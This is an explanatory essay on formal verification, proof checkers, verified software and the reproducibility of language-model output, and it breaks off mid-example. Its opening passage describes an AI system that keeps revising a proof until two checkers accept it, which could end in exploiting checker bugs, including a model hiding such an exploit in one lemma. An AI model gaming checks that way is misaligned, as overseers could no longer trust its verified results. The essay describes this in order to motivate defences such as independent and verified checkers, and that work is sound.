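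In July 2026, two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, accepted the same false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The bugs that let the disproof through the two checkers were unrelated.

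If invalid proofs arrived at random, one that fooled two checkers would be extraordinary, but it is much less surprising if someone is searching for bugs. Suppose checker B has a bug that makes it skip one kind of definition entirely. An attacker who discovers this can put anything in such a definition, including a trick that fools checker A. The attacker can therefore look for the two bugs separately and combine them. If each takes a week to find, defeating both takes about two weeks. So a second checker, which multiplies the protection against random errors, may only add to the work of someone looking for bugs.

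This can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system that keeps revising a proof until two checkers accept it is searching for anything that both accept. The easiest thing to find will usually be a valid proof, but if the statement is false, or true but too hard for the system to prove, it could be a flawed proof that passes because of bugs in the checkers.

A checker gives the best evidence when the AI had no chance to try its proof on that checker first. If a model revised a proof against Lean's kernel alone, for instance, it had no opportunity to adapt the proof to nanoda's faults, so nanoda's acceptance is stronger evidence. It also helps to record each checker's version, because old bugs can still be exploited where the checker hasn't been updated. The Lean Kernel Arena runs different checkers on a shared collection of proofs, including invalid ones that they should reject, so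 a trick discovered against one checker can be tested on the others.

The Collatz disproof was bound to attract suspicion, because most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true and computers have tested every starting number up to at least 2⁶⁸ and always reached 1. An invalid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have given mathematicians less reason for suspicion, because they had expected the hypothesis to be true for decades.

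The proof's length is a little reassuring, because someone with a proof of False could prove the hypothesis in a few lines instead of 17 million. But a model could also use valid reasoning until it got stuck on one lemma, then exploit a bug in the checker only there, and no reader would notice in a library of this size. Ruling that out requires a checker that doesn't have the bug.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

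Mint reports that two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This is a different kind of protection from adding another ordinary checker. If the theorem about con-leche is right and the program runs as written, no search will find an invalid proof that it accepts, however long or clever the search is, even with access to the checker.

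The proof about con-leche depends on several assumptions. Someone had to define what counts as a correct proof in Lean, and that definition could be wrong. Another checker had to accept the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that checker might have hidden a mistake. Gödel's theorem also means that any proof that Lean's logic never leads to a contradiction must assume something beyond that logic. We still have to trust the compiler and the processor too.

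A verified checker still makes an attacker's job much harder. An attacker can exploit a bug in an ordinary kernel by building a false proof around it. To defeat a verified checker, the attacker must find a mistake in the theorem about the checker that also corresponds to a real fault in the program, or attack the compiler or the hardware. People can also study that theorem once and reuse the checker for every later proof, which is a far better use of their time than reading 17 million lines of Lean. Verification doesn't seem to make a checker slow, either. In Sutherland's timings, con-leche finished more than eight times faster than nanoda on the Riemann export, though a difference in settings or hardware could account for part of that.

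A verified checker can't detect that a formal theorem differs from the one its author meant to prove. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, has started a registry called Palomar to address this. It takes claims from fixed versions of their source files, checks the proofs, and publishes the exact statement of each result with the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. Readers can then see what a theorem states, and whether anyone has objected, without searching the code.

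### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution of the Riemann Hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* adds that discussions were continuing.

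The rules normally require that a solution be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved". Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute later moved it to "Active problems". It also reports that the institute's board can accept a less conventional form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. The same article attributes the Lean proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019, so the change of category needs better confirmation.

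Waiting two years would add little to what the checkers have established about the logic, but it would give mathematicians time to learn how the proof works. The institute more or less assumes they will do so when it requires general acceptance. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told reporters that no human yet fully understands the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of its methods as a starting point for other mathematicians.

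## Specifying and verifying software

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone proved it. Software rarely comes with such a statement, so someone has to write down exactly what the program should do before verifying it. It is easy to write a specification that a useless program also satisfies.

### Hoare triples and loop invariants

The standard notation goes back to Tony Hoare's work of 1969. A Hoare triple has the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of program. P is the precondition, a statement about the data before C runs, and Q is the postcondition, a statement about the data afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example:

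`{x ≥ 0}  x := x + 1  {x ≥ 1}`

The symbol := means "becomes". To check an assignment like this, we replace x in the postcondition with its new value, x + 1. The result, x + 1 ≥ 1, must follow from the precondition, and it does.

Loops need another idea, because nobody can check each pass of a loop that may run a billion times. This program finds the largest of n numbers, a[0] to a[n−1], with the precondition n ≥ 1:

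```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The postcondition is that m is the largest of the n numbers. To prove it, we need a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is "m is the largest of the first i numbers, and i is at most n", and the proof has three parts:

1. Before the loop starts, i is 1 and m is a[0], which is the largest of the first one numbers.
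2. If the invariant is true at the top of the loop, it is true again after one more pass, because the program compares m with the next number, keeps the larger and adds 1 to i.
3. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i is at most n, it equals n, so m is the largest of all the numbers.

A program that runs forever satisfies every Hoare triple, because a triple only covers runs that finish. A full proof also has to show that the loop stops. This loop stops because n − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below zero.

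In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the programmer writes the precondition after `requires`, the postcondition after `ensures`, and the invariant next to the loop. Dafny turns the checks into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified programs, divides such a program into an implementation, a specification and proof material. In Dafny, the proof material includes "ghost" instructions, which guide the solver but have no effect when the program runs.

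### A sorting program that cheats

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting routine with a single postcondition, that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof checker will accept a very short proof that it does.

The programmer can add a postcondition that every value must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the cheat returns the empty list. The value 3 occurs twice in the input and never in the output, so the new postcondition is false. The cheat is still right when the input is empty, but the specification covers every input, so there is no valid proof that the cheat meets it.

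The counting matters because a specification that only required the same values to appear would let a program return [1, 3] and lose one of the 3s. With both conditions in place, [1, 3, 3] is the only output that passes, and any other list of numbers also has exactly one acceptable output. A list of people sorted by surname can have more than one, because two Smiths can come out in either order. Keeping them in their original order requires another condition. The first two conditions also don't limit how long the program takes.

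The specification for a sorting routine can also be another program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, and then proving that the fast program always gives the same output. For sorting, the slow program could keep picking out the smallest item left. People can then read a few simple lines instead of a clever algorithm.

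### Rice's theorem

No tool can report, for every program, whether that program sorts correctly. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute (rather than how their code is written) that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

For sorting, the theorem follows from Turing's result that no procedure can always determine whether a program will stop. Given any program A, we can build a program B that first runs A, discards the result, and then sorts its own input with a routine known to be correct. B sorts correctly if A stops, but never starts sorting if A runs forever. A tool that could always recognize a correct sorting program could therefore determine whether A stops.

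Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program sorts correctly, just as Church's result doesn't rule out proving a particular theorem. A tool can also answer for many programs and give up on the rest. Programmers can also write code that is easy to reason about. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel made 54 changes to its C code only to help with the proof.

### Verified systems in use

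A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls what memory each program can use and when it runs. Klein (2009) describes how the seL4 team specified what each operation of its microkernel should do and then proved, in Isabelle, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, although nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

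Much of the effort went into finding invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, for example that a reference in the kernel always points to an object of the expected type. In the first of the proof's two main stages, invariants took 80% of the work.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest. Verification exposed another 144. None of these involved a flawed algorithm, because the team had already found such flaws when it compared a detailed design with the abstract specification. The finished proof also implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or enters an infinite loop.

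seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as described. The original proof also assumed that the C compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiled code as well. Heiser (2026) adds that the verification currently applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

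The developers still fix bugs, mostly in code that the proofs leave out. Version 16.0.0, released in July (seL4, 2026), fixed a possible crash during cache maintenance on older Arm processors. The proofs assume that the kernel uses cache operations correctly, which is probably why they did not rule out this fault. seL4's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* announces another 2026 release with fixes for unverified configurations and code outside the scope of the proofs. The developers thank Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

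CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, reports that it has about 42,000 lines of Coq, roughly three quarters of which are the correctness proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code.

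Early versions of CompCert had problems too. But *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a passage from the paper reporting that, by 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. The passage also says CompCert had none of the bugs that Csmith found in the middle stages of all the other compilers. This is strong evidence for verification, because the same tests found bugs in every unverified compiler. Regehr, who helped create Csmith, cautions that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

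*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to work together even when some fail. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common in ordinary distributed systems.

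### The lean-zip case

The Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, provides a more recent example. Its main theorem takes any `data` and any compression `level`, with the precondition that `data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024`, or 1 GB. The postcondition is:

`decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data`

Here `.ok` means that decompression succeeded. The size limit has nothing to do with the zlib format. Claude had put a limit on the number of steps in part of the proof, and 1 GB was small enough to make the proof work. By June, as Lean shows, users could choose the maximum output size themselves. (A theorem of this kind was not new. Senjak (2018) had proved in Coq that decompression reverses compression for Deflate, the method at the heart of zlib.)

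*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't stop searching if it read that the code was supposed to be correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib.

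After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without first checking that size against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this check.

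The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then let a program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Whole numbers in Lean's logic have no upper limit, so n + 24 is always larger than n there. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean (2026) fixed it in version 4.28.1, released on 14 April, and the program now reports that it is out of memory.

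kirancodes compares the result with CompCert, where Csmith found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations. The comparison is a little generous to the lean-zip proofs. Most of the tools in the experiment looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language design prevents many memory errors even in programs that nobody has verified. Claude itself gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the code is hard to attack, but much weaker evidence that the round-trip theorem prevented bugs.

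### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof cannot, even in theory, guarantee how a computer will behave. An algorithm is an abstract object, so we can prove things about it as we can about triangles, but a running program is a physical process in a particular machine. Only observation can show whether that machine carries out the algorithm correctly, and observation never gives certainty. Fetzer thought that "program verification" confused the algorithm with the running program.

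The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them complained in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the field's goals, since verification is meant to reduce errors rather than remove all doubt. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculations describe an idealized bridge, and they are still worth doing even though a real bridge can have a cracked beam.

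The developers of seL4 accept Fetzer's main point. seL4 states that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world", and gives the example of a cosmic ray changing the contents of memory. Testing doesn't protect against cosmic rays either. A proof can still establish that the program meets its specification if the hardware behaves as described. The remaining doubt is about the hardware, which many other programs also use, and so test, every day.

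Fetzer seems to be right about guarantees, but his argument is a poor guide to where bugs are likely to be. The 16 bugs in the distributed systems and the two in lean-zip were in ordinary software or specifications that the proofs assumed to be correct, and none came from a physical fault. Fetzer was concerned only with the gap between the implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, gives a more useful picture. He argues that this gap is a serious difficulty, but that so are the gaps between the properties people care about and the specification, and between the specification and the implementation.

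That gap does cause trouble when software handles secrets. seL4 has a proof that information can't leak between programs that should be separate, but the proof covers only the channels in its model of the hardware. Operations on a real processor take measurable time, and an attacker may be able to work out a secret from the timing. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their model leaves out some channels. The proof is still valid, but users can't conclude from it that a physical machine won't leak secrets through those channels.

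### AI systems that write code and proofs

Twenty person-years is too expensive for most software. Metz reports in the New York Times that several start-ups, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use AI and Lean to do such work in hours or days. He adds that someone must still write the specification first. Recent results are impressive, but researchers count success in different ways.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that gives Anthropic's Fable 5 model a set of Lean tools and lets it split a proof among many copies of itself. EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of programs with specifications in Lean, meaning that Lean accepted a proof either that the program meets its specification or that it doesn't. On another benchmark, NTP4VC, it resolved 597 of 600 tasks,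 with 588 proofs and nine refutations. A refutation is useful because it shows that either the program or the specification is wrong, but it doesn't produce a verified program.

Because these benchmarks had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one called AEGIS. One AI agent wrote programs in Rust, another wrote specifications for them, and EasyProver then tried to prove each specification, which it could not change. An automatic translator had turned the programs into Lean, so the proofs had to deal with details such as numbers that overflow. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%) within a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. The time limit makes it hard to tell how many of the remaining statements it could have proved with more time.

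*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes Dafny code, invariants and termination arguments, and revises them when the verifier rejects them. It got 725 of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark past the verifier, and did substantially better than GPT-5.5 alone on a new set of 250 competition problems. Breen and colleagues also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things.

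CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems, also requires the AI to write the specification from an English description. The AI must prove its specification equivalent to one that a person wrote, then write a program and prove that it meets the human specification. When the benchmark first appeared, the best systems solved one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best result was 59 problems. The paper also reports apparent errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. On the problems with sound materials, the best success rate was 96.2%. The equivalence test can also pass a useless specification when the human one is equally useless, because two specifications that are both impossible to satisfy are logically equivalent.

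In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether they would finish, but not whether they returned the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

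Most of this is better attributed to the prompt than to the model, because the prompt's example had no postcondition either. The 1.9% figure also excludes programs with a sensible postcondition written directly into the code. Still, anyone who saw only the 99.1% figure would badly misjudge what the verifier had established.

A postcondition can also be too weak, as in the sorting example. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result to be at least 0. For the list [5, 3, 7], the program can return 0 and pass. Their system, VCG, requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.48% of its verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. They recommend testing the specification too, by checking that the postcondition rejects answers known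 to be wrong. For a sorting routine, one of those wrong answers should be the empty list.

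## Reproducible computation and what it shows

A proof about a program requires a specification, but anyone can run a program twice and compare the results without one. The fifth premise of the argument for reliable AI, that anyone can repeat a check and get the same verdict, depends on this kind of repetition. But people use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things.

Suppose a hospital reports that a new drug lowered its patients' blood pressure by an average of 5.2 points. A statistician who reruns the hospital's program on the same data should get exactly the same number, down to the last digit. So far, "reproducible" has meant this bit-for-bit repetition, which shows that the reported number came from that program and that data. If a second hospital gives the drug to new patients, analyses the results with its own software and finds a drop of about 5 points, it has replicated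 the finding, even though the digits differ. A second study with a different blood-pressure monitor might also reveal that the first hospital's monitor was faulty, which rerunning the original program could not do.

The third sense applies to systems that take questions in ordinary language. An answer is stable if it stays the same when someone asks the question in different words. A perfectly reproducible language model could still answer "yes" to "Is this drug safe with aspirin?" and "no" to "Can I take aspirin with this drug?"

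### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Most people run software that somebody else compiled. Even if they can read the source code, they can't easily tell whether the binary, the file of machine instructions they download, came from that source. An attacker who breaks into the computer that compiles the program can add malicious code to the binary without changing the source.

OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate the binary bit for bit. Independent parties can then compile the source and compare their binaries with the published one. If an attacker has altered only the official binary, it won't match the others.

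Binaries can also differ when nobody has tampered with them. Some compilers record the name of the folder they ran in, so building the same code in two different folders produces different binaries, and some write their output in an order that varies from run to run. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) points out that a single cause of this kind makes the whole build non-reproducible. The team behind the programming language Go removed ten such causes, and since August 2023 anyone has been able to produce identical copies of Go's compiler and related tools on different operating systems and processors.

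Matching binaries are little comfort if everyone used the same corrupted compiler. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described an attack that exploits this. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password.
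2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the new compiler and restores the original source.

Now the source code of both programs is clean, but the compiler still adds the back door to every login program and copies this behavior into every later version of itself. *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) recounts that Thompson tried this on an experimental victim and logged in without a password. The victim didn't notice even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also altered the tool used to examine it.

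*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposes a way to test a suspect compiler, A, using an independent compiler, B. The tester first compiles A's source with B. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source specifies, but its machine code will look different from A's because B generates code differently. The tester then uses this compiler to compile A's source again. The new binary should be identical to the one A produces from its own source, since both were compiled by programs that follow that source. If A contains Thompson's trick, the two binaries differ. Wheeler supplied a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large C compiler.

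The comparison makes sense only if compiler A gives the same output every time, so the test needs reproducibility as well as independence. The test also fails if compiler B contains the same trick, but to arrange that, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways. Mathematicians get similar protection by rerunning a Lean proof through independent checkers.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

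A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software normally picks one of the high-scoring tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

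The trouble begins with rounding. Computers often store numbers in a format called double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In this format, the grouping of a sum can change the result:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Binary notation can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation can't express 1/3 exactly, and computers also round after each addition. Language models usually compute with far fewer digits, which makes the rounding errors larger. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

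Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the usual routines for generating text don't add results in the order that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish. The cores' unpredictable timing, a common explanation for why a language model's output varies between runs, is therefore mostly not the cause. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

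The other people using the server change from one run to the next. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its GPU routines divide the work according to the size of the batch. Suppose each request requires a sum of 1,000 numbers. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add all its numbers in sequence. In a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the routine may split each sum into four pieces of 250, give each piece to a different core and add the four results. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding.

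If the server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would give the same answers, but a user can't arrange that. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) therefore separates variation between identical runs, which is uncommon when models generate text, from variation caused by the other requests in the batch.

The rounding usually doesn't change the text. If the best token scores 20.1 and the next scores 17.3, a change of 0.01 doesn't affect the choice. But if they score 20.104 and 20.101, the same change can make the model choose the second token instead. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the rest of the answer can then turn out quite differently.

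Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 later split into at least 72 versions, since the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts.

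The lab then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. One way is to split each sum into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces, so that 1,000 numbers always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generating them was slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

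### Deterministic modes in 2026

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, now have modes based on this work that users have to switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described its version as a beta in November 2026. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode also works above temperature 0, because a number called a seed fixes the random choices. For example, a request for a joke returns the same joke whenever the seed is the same, and a different one when the seed changes.

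Speed remains the main obstacle. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured an average slowdown of about 34% in deterministic mode and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. If one request in a batch needs a deterministic answer, the slower routines may have to process the whole batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that this could cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast routines and pads batches to a fixed shape so the routines divide the work the same way each time.

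The modes also don't cover everything a server does. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) compared the exact scores that models produced when a server batched requests differently, split up a long prompt, or reused earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, while SGLang's passed with one set of attention routines and failed with another. With Gemma3-4B, both modes failed at least some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 cases that split the prompt differently. But Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug.

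Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, comes with machine-checked proofs that it is deterministic. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. Formal verification works here because the specification only requires two outputs to be equal, so no one has to define a good answer. But the specification is weak, like the one that allowed a sorting program to return an empty list. A server that gave the same scores for every prompt would satisfy it, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic system could still calculate the wrong scores.

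### What determinism is good for

An engineer who can reproduce a failure is much more likely to find its cause. Determinism also lets an auditor rerun a model to confirm that it produced a recorded answer.

The same test can reveal tampering. A company that pays for answers from a large open model may suspect that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. If both use batch-invariant routines on the same hardware, the company can run the real model once and check that the tokens match exactly. *DiFR* (2025) notes that providers use different GPUs and software, so even an honest provider's answers may not match. The company also needs its own copy of the model, so the test doesn't work for models that developers keep private.

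Reproducibility doesn't make the answers more accurate, since a deterministic model that gives Boston as Feynman's birthplace will repeat the error on every run. Variation between runs can at least warn the user that the model was close to giving another answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, on the grounds that variability is essential to how these models work. Seeds address much of this objection, since a user can generate 50 varied answers with 50 seeds and repeat any of them exactly.

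If a language model does the checking, determinism can make its verdicts repeatable, as the fifth premise requires. But this guarantee covers only identical text, so the verdict may change if someone changes even one word.

### Rewording the question

Rewording questions seems to have a fairly small effect on models' average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points.

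But gains on some questions can hide losses on others. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of one set of factual questions right in their original wording, and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across the wordings of each question. Yet the result changed for 13.9% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, so they didn't affect accuracy. One small model's result changed for 23.1% of the questions, but its overall score stayed the same.

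*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. The study tested eight open models with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. One problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the correct answer, 188 mm, in the original wording, in a very polite version and in one addressed to an artist. When the problem was rewritten as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the whole set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. Its score fell to 38.2% when a problem counted only if Phi-4 got every wording right, and rose to 99.2% when one correct wording was enough.

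The 38.2% is compatible with high accuracy on each wording. A model with a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. The strictest score therefore depends heavily on how many rewordings the researchers try. It is the right measure for someone who needs every phrasing to work, but the average matters more to a user who asks once.

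Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain when the wording changes. They lose more partly because a model that already scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

Both studies used temperature 0 so that any change in the answers would come from the wording. The Feynman experiment shows that temperature 0 doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so batching may have caused some of the changes. Asking the original question 20 times would show how many changes occur without rewording.

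A bigger difficulty is that there is no exact rule for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, with 92% to 98% agreement depending on the set. Thakur and colleagues used language models to write the rewordings, check them and grade the answers. When they switched to other models, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36.2%. Researchers can sometimes prove that a fixed list of word substitutions won't change a model's answer, but they can't list every way to ask a question.

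Other studies mostly find moderate drops in accuracy. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5% when the questions referred to things indirectly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrases of one widely used test and only one did better, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the paraphrases were no harder than the originals, this suggests that the models had seen the original questions, or very similar ones, in training. Paraphrases may understate the problem, because *Brittlebench* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model makes a question easier when it rewrites it in standard language. In its tests, typos and odd spacing lowered even the largest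 models' scores by several points.

These studies don't include the strongest models of 2026, which may well be more stable.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a remedy, having the model paraphrase the question several times before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers to factual questions. But several of them declined to answer much less often, and most of their extra answers were wrong. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

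## Proving properties of a neural network

The rewording experiments tried only some versions of each question, so nobody knows how a model would have answered the rest. A proof could cover every version in a set, as the lean-zip theorem covers every input up to its size limit. A neural network is also a program, and its specification has a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. Verifying the network means proving that every input in a stated set produces an acceptable output. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that tools usually look for a violation. Any violation a tool finds is a counterexample that anyone can run, and the property is true if the tool shows that no violation is possible.

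The standard property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image it correctly labels "frog" if it gives the same label to every image made by changing each colour value by at most some small amount, ε. Researchers care about this because attackers can often make an ordinary network switch labels with changes too small for people to notice.

Testing can't establish local robustness. An image in CIFAR-10, a common test set, consists of 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same, rise by 1 or fall by 1, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² images to try, a number with 1,466 digits.

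### Interval arithmetic by hand

Interval arithmetic covers all of these inputs at once by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here is a network small enough to do by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − h2 + 0.3
```

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y is always positive.

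1. The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The smallest possible value of x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7. So h2 also lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Therefore y is at least 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1.

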